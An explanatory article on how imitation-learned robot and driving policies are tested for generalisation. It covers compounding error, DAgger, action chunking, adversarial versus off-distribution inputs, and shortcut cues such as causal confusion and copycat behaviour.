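# Adversarial and off-distribution tests of whether imitation policies generalise

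## Imitation policies and the two kinds of test

An imitation policy is a function from observations to actions, trained to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The observations may be camera images, the positions of nearby cars or a chess position, and the actions may be joint movements, steering commands or chess moves. Engineers use imitation when people can do a task but cannot easily write down the rules for it. In the late 1980s a neural network learned to steer a van from a human driver's example, and many of today's robot arms also learn their tasks from demonstrations.

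No set of demonstrations covers everything a policy will meet, so testers try policies on inputs that the demonstrations did not contain. They do this in two ways. Some search for an input on which the policy fails, usually by making tiny changes to an image. Others change the situation in ways that might occur in everyday life, such as moving a camera or swapping a carrot for a courgette, and count how often the policy still succeeds. Both methods easily produce failures, but it is much harder to establish what a failure or a pass shows about the policy's behaviour outside its data.

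### Copying an operator

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a low-cost arm with six joints has to pick up a green ball, with two red balls nearby as distractors, and drop it into a basket. An operator did this 225 times by remote control. Thirty times a second, a computer stored the images from a camera in front of the board and a camera on the wrist, the positions of the six joints, and the operator's command. Each time step gives one training pair. The observation, $s$, is the images and joint positions, and the action, $a$, is the six commanded joint values.

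The training distribution is the probability distribution of situations from which the demonstrations came. For this arm, it includes green balls almost anywhere on a patch of board about 200 mm across, light of roughly 500 lux, and an arm under competent control. It does not include a blue ball, a dark room or (unless the operator made a mistake) an arm that has just missed its target.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train an imitation policy, is supervised learning on these pairs: given $s$, predict $a$. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, write the plainest version as a mean squared error:

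$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The formula sums the squared differences between the predicted and recorded actions over the joints, then averages over all pairs. It has no term for the ball or the basket, so training only makes the policy imitate the operator, and any success at the task has to result from that imitation.

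A policy trained to minimise squared error can learn the average of several good actions, and that average may fail. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that one can lift by the handle or by the rim: both grasps work, but their average may not. Suppose that in otherwise identical situations the operator turned the wrist to +30° half the time and to −30° the other half. Always predicting +30° gives an expected squared error of 1,800, while always predicting 0°, a grasp that nobody demonstrated, gives only 900. Newer methods use other losses partly for this reason. Diffusion Policy, for instance, learns to remove noise from corrupted action sequences, so at run time it can start from random numbers and arrive at one plausible movement instead of a blend of several.

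### Held-out loss, open-loop tests and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to judge a policy is to compute its loss on demonstrations kept out of training. Cowling held out 25 of the 225. For plain behaviour cloning, this held-out loss measures error in the actions. For Diffusion Policy, it measures how well the network repairs corrupted actions, so Cowling also compared the actions each policy produced with the operator's. Both tests are open-loop, meaning they compare predictions with recordings without moving the robot. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the policy's actions, which change the next camera image. Each run on the task is a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. Only a closed-loop test exposes compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the policy into situations it was not trained on.

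A policy can score well on held-out demonstrations and still fail to move the real arm. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 of the resulting models on the held-out set, and ran them on the real arm for 930 rollouts in total. Diffusion Policy models trained on the unedited recordings had the lowest held-out action error, but they succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% the arm never left its resting position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the operator always moved. They also included a short pause before the operator's first movement, when holding still is correct, so a policy that never starts scores well on those frames. When Cowling cut the pause out of the training recordings, successes in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70.

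The ranking across policies needs some care because Cowling measured each policy's error over the number of steps it executes before planning again, which ranged from 24 to 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 avoid this problem because both run for 50 steps at a time. Both are vision-language-action models, large imitation policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly the whole gap came from SmolVLA failing to start. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

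This result comes from one task on one arm in one laboratory, but other groups have found the same weakness. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tasks that researchers still use, including Lift (raise a cube), Can (move a drink can between bins) and Square (fit a square nut over a rod), with 200 demonstrations of each from one experienced operator. Choosing the saved model with the lowest validation loss, or the last one saved, gave a policy between 10% and 100% worse than the best model from the same training run. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 policies in simulation and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between held-out squared error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Counting only the decisive moments,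 such as the grasp, and matching the predictions to the way the robot executes them strengthened the correlation to −0.87. Open-loop error is therefore useful if it covers the moments that matter and the failures of interest can occur in a recording.

Success rates are noisy. A rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after 10 rollouts, 7 points after 50 and 3.5 after 200. The Toyota Research Institute study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) used 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts for each task, policy and condition. Many comparisons in robotics use far fewer.

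### Three meanings of generalising

Researchers mean quite different things when they say that a policy "generalises". Let $F(\pi,x)=1$ if policy $\pi$ fails on input $x$ and $0$ otherwise, and let $P$ be the training distribution.

In the weakest sense, the policy works on new samples from the distribution that produced its demonstrations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[F(\pi,x)\big]$$

The nominal failure rate is how often a policy fails under test conditions that match those of the demonstrations. In its simulations, the Toyota team drew new starting positions from the training distribution. Even this rate depends partly on the tester's choices. The team notes that widening the range of starting positions can easily lower a success rate, so it puts more weight on differences between policies than on absolute rates.

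A more demanding sense covers ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formalised it for image classifiers as an average over a set $C$ of changes such as blur, fog and noise. In terms of failures it reads:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[F(\pi,c(x))\big]$$

The result depends heavily on how often each change $c$ occurs in $C$. Ideally those frequencies would match the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead chose fifteen types of corruption at five levels of severity and weighted the types equally, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't reflect how often each type occurs in practice.

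Robots face more kinds of ordinary change, and some of these alter the correct behaviour. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", by whether they affect the images, the instruction or the actions that an expert would take. Moving the camera or adding an irrelevant object affects only the images. Moving the carrot affects the images and the expert's actions, because the arm must reach somewhere else. Replacing the carrot with a courgette affects all three. If only the images change, the recorded actions are still correct, so an open-loop test is still possible. If the correct action changes, the tester needs new demonstrations or a closed-loop test.

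Good results under nominal conditions do not show how well a policy will cope with such changes. The Toyota team compared policies trained from scratch on a single task with policies pretrained on a large collection of tasks. The pretrained policies were better by a statistically significant margin on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under nominal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 after deliberate changes to the scene.

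The strictest sense concerns the worst input within a set. The tester fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, and looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ inside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}F(\pi,x+\delta)\Big]$$

With camera images, the limit is often that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The worst case over the permitted changes does not measure how often the policy fails. If one in 10,000 of them makes the arm drop the ball, the average failure rate is 0.01%, but the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

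The position of the maximum matters as well. In the formula above the tester may pick a different $\delta$ for every input. Kalra and colleagues put the maximum outside the average and use the policy's training loss in place of $F$, so that a single fixed pattern has to do damage across all images:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),a)\big]$$

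A single pattern applied to every image can never do more damage, by the same measure, than patterns fitted to each image separately. But it is far easier to use against a running robot, because it requires no new computation while the arm moves.

### Adversarial examples and off-distribution inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" in work on image classifiers. Given an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce some other label $l$:

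$$\min_r\lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\;x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within their legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found a barely visible change for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In their tests on handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while much smaller changes found by the search, of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". For a policy, an adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes the policy fail, usually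 through a change small enough that the right action stays the same.

An off-distribution input is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution, whether or not anyone chose it to cause failure. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires the input to be impossible under the training distribution. This is too strict for real cameras, because sensor noise gives almost any image some tiny probability. Under either definition, the task and the training data, not the model, determine whether an input is off-distribution, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes clear. Whether an input is adversarial does depend on the model, because an image that makes one policy fail may not affect another.

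An input can be adversarial without being off-distribution. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Because they had defined the data, they knew exactly which inputs belonged to the distribution. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then found errors by searching only along the surface of a sphere, where every point was a legitimate sample with an unchanged label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The task is artificial, and the network is a classifier, not a policy.

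Cowling's laboratory provides the opposite case, a test that was off-distribution but not adversarial. The operator recorded the demonstrations in light of about 500 lux, and the test rollouts took place in the room's ordinary lighting of 117 to 394 lux. Nobody chose the dimmer light to defeat a policy. It did little harm to ACT, one of the four policy types, which predicts 100 steps of movement at a time. After training on 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts in that light. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy models did much worse. They started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts under brighter light and in 2 of 50 under the dim light.

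*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relates the two kinds of test through the error set $E$, the set of inputs a model gets wrong. Random trials under a changed distribution $Q$ estimate $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim Q}[x\in E]$, the share of that distribution that falls inside the error set. An adversarial search estimates $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P}[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon]$, the share of inputs from the familiar distribution $P$ that have an error within distance $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for their spheres, the two quantities constrain each other. With $n$ dimensions and an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is roughly 0.10, however the errors are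 arranged. The proof relies on the geometry of the sphere, which does not apply to pictures of a board with three balls on it, so estimating a real arm's failure rate requires further assumptions or tests.

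## How a learned driver drifts away from its training data

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, which took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image and chose one of 45 turn curvatures. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. On new artificial images, the network's choice was within two curvatures of the correct one about 90% of the time. It also steered the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

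Pomerleau hoped to train his network on recordings of a human driver instead of artificial images. But he saw that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings would contain no examples of getting back there after a mistake. A network driving by itself is bound to stray sometimes, and it would not have been trained to recover.

The later version, which Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a human driver and used software to create the missing views. For each camera image, the software made seven copies shifted to the left and seven shifted to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. It moved nearby parts of the image more than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's recorded steering to allow for the displacement.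 After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

This works for a van because simple geometry gives the right steering when the vehicle is half a metre too far left, but there is no such formula for a robot arm that has just nudged a ball out of reach.

ALVINN also handled a sharp curve badly when Pomerleau trained it on artificial roads with gentler curves than the test road. This differs from drift, in which the policy's own steering takes the van towards the verge and so produces the off-distribution input.

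### From one mistake to many

The policy's actions determine which states come next, so the training and test distributions differ even if the road, weather and van are the same. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose that the actions come from a short list, such as left, straight and right, so that at each step the policy either matches the expert or does not. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ (here an error rate, not a perturbation budget) be the average probability of a mismatch on the expert's states, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a rollout. For a policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$, the bound is:

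$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

A short argument gives this result. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still on the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, the training data offer no guarantee, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1:

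$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

A 100-step task lasts just over three seconds on an arm that acts thirty times a second. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 would make 0.1 mistakes per rollout on average if it always stayed on the expert's states. If it has that error rate at every step and never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9, and the bound is 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these figures to 0.2, about 19 and 40.

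The rollouts are uneven, which the average does not show. Without recovery, about 90% of them contain no mistakes, and the rest lose roughly half their length.

A policy reaches the full bound of 10 if all its error falls on the first step. If it has a 10% chance of a wrong first action and then imitates the expert perfectly on the expert's states, its error averages 0.001 over the 100 steps, but one rollout in ten goes wrong from the first step. Cowling's arm failed in much the same way when it never started moving.

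### Collecting labels where the policy goes

Recording more good driving does little to reduce this drift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off per lap, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries.

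A cloned policy also drifted away from its training data in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned policy sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states that the policy itself reaches:

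1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, while the expert labels each state with the action that the expert would have taken.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

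Each round added one lap on the kart track, or about 1,000 labelled images, to the training data. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

The theory explains when to expect this. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure $\varepsilon$ on the policy's own states instead of the expert's. Then:

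$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with $T$. With $u=3$ and the earlier figures, it falls from 10 to 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible, as when an arm drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound again grows quadratically.

However, the two values of $\varepsilon$ are not interchangeable, because recovery states can be harder to learn than ordinary ones. DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best policy of the chosen type fits the combined data, and it requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$.

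A planning program can supply labels for any state, but people find it awkward to say how they would steer while something else is steering. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that rapid switching between expert and policy also makes a robot oscillate, which makes good corrections even harder. Many robotics groups therefore use a variant called HG-DAgger, in which the person takes over when the situation looks unsafe and hands control back afterwards. This gives cleaner corrections, but long stretches of human control move the robot away from the states the policy would have reached.

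### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The quadratic bound counts mismatches between the policy's actions and the expert's, which suits button presses much better than motor commands. If the expert commands 30° and the policy commands 30.01°, that counts as a mismatch, so the mismatch rate $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 on almost any robot arm and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a function of limited slope on an interval. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, but its expected mismatch rate is still 1.

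One might still hope that small errors stay small when the physical system is forgiving. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assume a very forgiving one. In their systems, the effect of any push shrinks exponentially with time, both when nobody is controlling the system and when the expert is. They call this exponential stability. Even so, they prove that there are tasks on which the best achievable error on the expert's states is at most a constant times $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that falls as the number of demonstrations $n$ rises, while some version of the task forces a deployment error of at least

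$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy responds to changes in state, and $M$ limits how sharply that response can bend. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200, so a very small error can grow to the cap within an ordinary task.

The proof centres on two small systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, and near the resting point the demonstrations show only how the expert responds to the second. A linear policy that copies this response exactly has one relevant number left to choose, $a$, its response to drift in the first coordinate. When the construction's free parameter is one half, each step multiplies the drift by $1.5+a$ in one system and by $a-0.875$ in the other.

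In the first system, the expert uses $a=-1.5$, which cancels the drift at once. Using the same value in the second system multiplies the drift by −2.375. The best single value for both systems, $a=-0.3125$, still makes the drift grow by 19% per step in each, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. With no control, the drift would die away in either system, but the policy would no longer copy the expert. The small initial error comes from another part of the task, which no finite number of demonstrations can teach perfectly.

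The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics and has no further contact with the expert or the system after the demonstrations. The policy must respond smoothly, use only the current state, and have the same randomness (if any) in every state. Under these conditions, the result holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning. It is a worst-case result, which proves that such tasks exist but not how many real tasks resemble them.

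Relaxing the limits on the policy can make the construction fail. In simulations of the hard system, Diffusion Policy, whose randomness can vary from state to state, drifted less than plain behaviour cloning. Plain behaviour cloning also does better when the expert's states are spread widely and smoothly enough. Its deployment error then exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows only linearly with $T$, apart from a small term for rare states. But if the system diverges without control and has enough dimensions, no policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

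### Action chunking and deliberate noise

Many robot policies already use action chunking, which turns out to help with this drift. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before looking at the state again. ACT, one of the policy types on Cowling's arm, works this way. Engineers have given various reasons for chunking, such as smoother motion and more time for a slow network to compute. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason that applies even to a simple expert that sees the full state.

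In the two-system example, the drift grows because the policy reacts to it wrongly at every step. The policy does not react while it executes a chunk of actions, so a stable system has time to shrink the drift by itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the deployment error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, regardless of task length. The guarantee also requires the learned policy to be stable under some simulated model of the dynamics, though that model need not be accurate. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

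Whether chunking helps against compounding error depends on the robot. On Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task from the same benchmark as Lift, Can and Square, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead mattered much less. Arms like this one usually receive target positions, and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target, which provides the stability the theorem needs. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking severely damaged its performance.

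For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add a random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before the system executes it, but record the action the expert intended. If the disturbance jerks a van to the left, the following images show the van out of place and the labels record the expert steering it back. This produces much the same examples as Pomerleau's shifted images, without a formula for the correction.

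When noise moved each HalfCheetah action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the disturbed actions as labels ruined the policy, while recording the intended actions improved it. The training set also needs undisturbed demonstrations, because disturbed ones drift away from the expert's normal path. If half the demonstrations are of each kind, the dynamics are smooth, and the expert recovers from disturbances, the bound on squared deployment error grows linearly with $T$. On HalfCheetah, one round of this collection matched DAgger, which needs repeated rounds. Some control problems involve abrupt changes, so the smoothness assumption limits where this bound applies. Random disturbances may also be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, according to the paper.

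*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces the idea, which predates the proof, to DART, a 2017 method that disturbs the expert's actions during recording. The paper also offers a version that needs no new recordings. This version learns from the demonstrations how observations and actions vary together, then generates new observation-action pairs.

Choosing the amount of noise has been difficult, because too little fails to cover the policy's errors and too much wastes data on states the policy will never reach. Wang and Kantor estimate the amount by comparing the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones and by simulating how far the policy strays. In simulated reaching tasks, this matched the best noise level they found by trying many. Their expert was a planning program, so it is unclear how well the method works with human corrections.

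Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that noise improved success in some settings, but it found no clear evidence that noise let policies work with shorter chunks. The paper acknowledges that this experiment is a poor test of the theory, because the scripted expert relied on more than the current state. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studied a modular-addition task that a model solves step by step, with an expert whose own answers contained errors. A little noise sometimes sped up learning from fixed demonstrations, but more noise over longer sequences corrupted most of the demonstrations. Querying the expert on the model's own partial answers, as DAgger does, remained stable across nearly all the sequence lengths and noise levels.

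### Why a low held-out loss is not enough

In the two-system example, every value of $a$ gives the same held-out loss because the recordings near the resting point contain no drift in the first coordinate. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish a good value from a disastrous one. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning policy on their hard system, its validation loss fell while its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. They built that system to be difficult, but open-loop and closed-loop scores also disagree for current driving planners.

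Rollouts under nominal conditions expose this kind of failure, but sometimes slowly. If a policy has an error rate of 0.001 per step, a tester who runs ten 100-step rollouts has a 37% chance of seeing no mistake, and so learning nothing about whether the policy can recover from one. Starting the van half a metre off centre tests recovery in every rollout. An open-loop test can also cover recovery when the right correction is known, as it was for Pomerleau's shifted images.

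The tester still has to decide how far to move the van. A policy that never strays more than 20 centimetres by itself might fail from 2 metres, but that failure would occur on the road only if something else, such as a gust of wind, put the van there. The tester can use rollouts to estimate how far the policy strays by itself, and displacements of about that size matter most to its failure rate in use.

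## Policies that learn the wrong cue

Displacing a van shows whether a policy can recover, but not which part of the image it steers by. If two features of a scene always occur together in the demonstrations, either one predicts the expert's action equally well, so the held-out loss cannot show which one the policy uses. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the expert's action in the training data but is not the reason for it. To detect one, a tester changes the scene so that the two cues call for different actions, then watches which action the policy takes.

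### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two driving policies trained by behaviour cloning. The first is trained on images that show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

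In the recordings, the brake light predicts braking very well because drivers hold the brake for a while, so the light is already on in each braking frame after the first. Recognising a pedestrian is harder, and it reduces the loss very little once the light predicts nearly all the braking. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will not start braking.

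Extra information can make a driving policy worse. If its input includes the brake light, the policy can learn to brake when the light is on. This shortcut does no harm in an open-loop test, because the light and the brake still coincide in the recordings. They stop coinciding when the policy's own actions start to control the light.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for five tasks. For MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) and Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop), they added it to the state variables, and for three Atari games they printed a symbol for it on the screen. They also trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. Those without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations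 grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in the video game GTA V, as strong evidence of the same confusion. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered 145 units of distance, against 269 for the other policy, and had about twice as many collisions. This is weaker evidence than De Haan and colleagues' own experiments, because the path contains much besides the previous action, and nobody varied its parts separately.

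### Finding the cause by intervention

Better statistics on the recordings do not solve the problem. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action. One of the two real causes shared less (0.377 bits) and the other only slightly more (0.707 bits). A common next step is to measure how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. Here each variable added only 0.013 to 0.027 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state, so by that criterion none of them would be a cause.

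An intervention sets a variable by hand instead of waiting for it to change. If someone switches the brake light on at random moments, the expert's braking does not respond:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\gg p(\text{brake}),\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=p(\text{brake})$$

The left-hand statement describes the recordings, and the right-hand one describes what happens when the light is set from outside. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy that matches the expert's responses to all such interventions must rely on the same causes as the expert.

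The method searches for the input variables that cause the expert's actions. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so it trains one network with random subsets of the variables blanked out and gives it the list of blanks as a further input. The trained network provides a policy for every subset. The method then runs policies for different subsets in the environment and uses the total reward of each run to estimate how much each variable helps. Alternatively, it asks the expert for the right action in the states where the policies disagree most.

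In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. DAgger, given the same misleading input, needed hundreds of expert queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do well. In the Atari games, querying the expert did not work, but running the policies improved the scores.

The search needs inputs in which each number represents one thing. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar variables, scores fell from −137 to −145 for the search with policy runs and from −140 to −165 for the search with expert queries. For Atari, they first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Robot cameras make this harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the idea to a robot policy whose image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, and acknowledges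 that trying every subset of them is impossible.

### A driver that does not start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in a realistic driving simulator for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Its inputs were a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". When a car in the demonstrations is stopped at a red light, the expert keeps it stopped at almost every moment, so low speed predicts no throttle. The cloned car stops too often and has trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem. They counted it whenever an episode ran out of time and the car had not used the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds.

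Policies trained on 100 hours of driving failed because of inertia in a larger share of episodes than policies trained on 10 hours.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

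The larger dataset hurt performance only when both the town and the weather were new. The exact figures are unstable, since two policies that differed only in random seed could fail in different ways, one by hitting other cars and the other by stopping too much.

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in the data, because extra hours add a lot of waiting and little variety. But Park and Levine (2026) found in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that a larger dataset can slightly reduce performance even when it comes from the same distribution. In one simulated block task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse than policies trained on 10,000, averaged over four independent draws of the data. A drop in performance with more data therefore does not prove that the added data were biased.

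As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to pick up visual signs of whether the car should be moving. This raised success from 66% to 90% in the empty new town with new weather, though some cars still failed to start. The improvement supports their explanation, but a more direct test would be to give a stationary car at a green light a false speed reading of 20 km/h and see whether it pulls away.

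### Copying the last action

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats inertia, causal confusion and the "copycat" problem as different names for one failure, in which a policy predicts the next action from the previous ones. If a recording has ten frames per second and the driver holds the brake for 20 seconds before pulling away, a policy that repeats the last action gets about 200 frames right and one wrong, but the wrong one is the only frame where the action had to change. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily work out past actions from what it sees. Two successive camera images are often enough to work them out.

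Not all newer policies have this fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Actions from policies trained with a regression loss were more predictable than the expert's, as expected if the policies copied past actions. Actions from diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's, so these policies relied too little on their past actions.

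A policy that uses history can still learn the wrong cue. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to type a seven-digit password, which requires keeping track of how many buttons it has pressed. Training the network to predict that number as well made its predictions more accurate on new expert demonstrations. On the policy's own rollouts, however, the extra training lowered prediction accuracy from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from features of the expert's histories that no longer held once the arm made mistakes.

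Park and Levine gave their policies a history of past states and unlimited fresh demonstrations. The loss fell, but performance got worse. Copying may explain this, but a longer input also gives a policy more ways to go off-distribution, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Shortcuts from patchwork datasets

Large robot datasets can produce shortcuts that don't depend on history. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different sub-datasets in the collection.

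Xing and colleagues trace this to how the collection is put together. They used pretrained vision networks to compare the first image of each episode in 27 of its sub-datasets, and found far less variety within each sub-dataset than in ordinary image collections. The sub-datasets also barely overlap, with only 165 of 182,158 distinct tasks appearing in more than one. A camera angle or a table can therefore identify the laboratory that recorded an episode, which narrows the likely tasks to a few.

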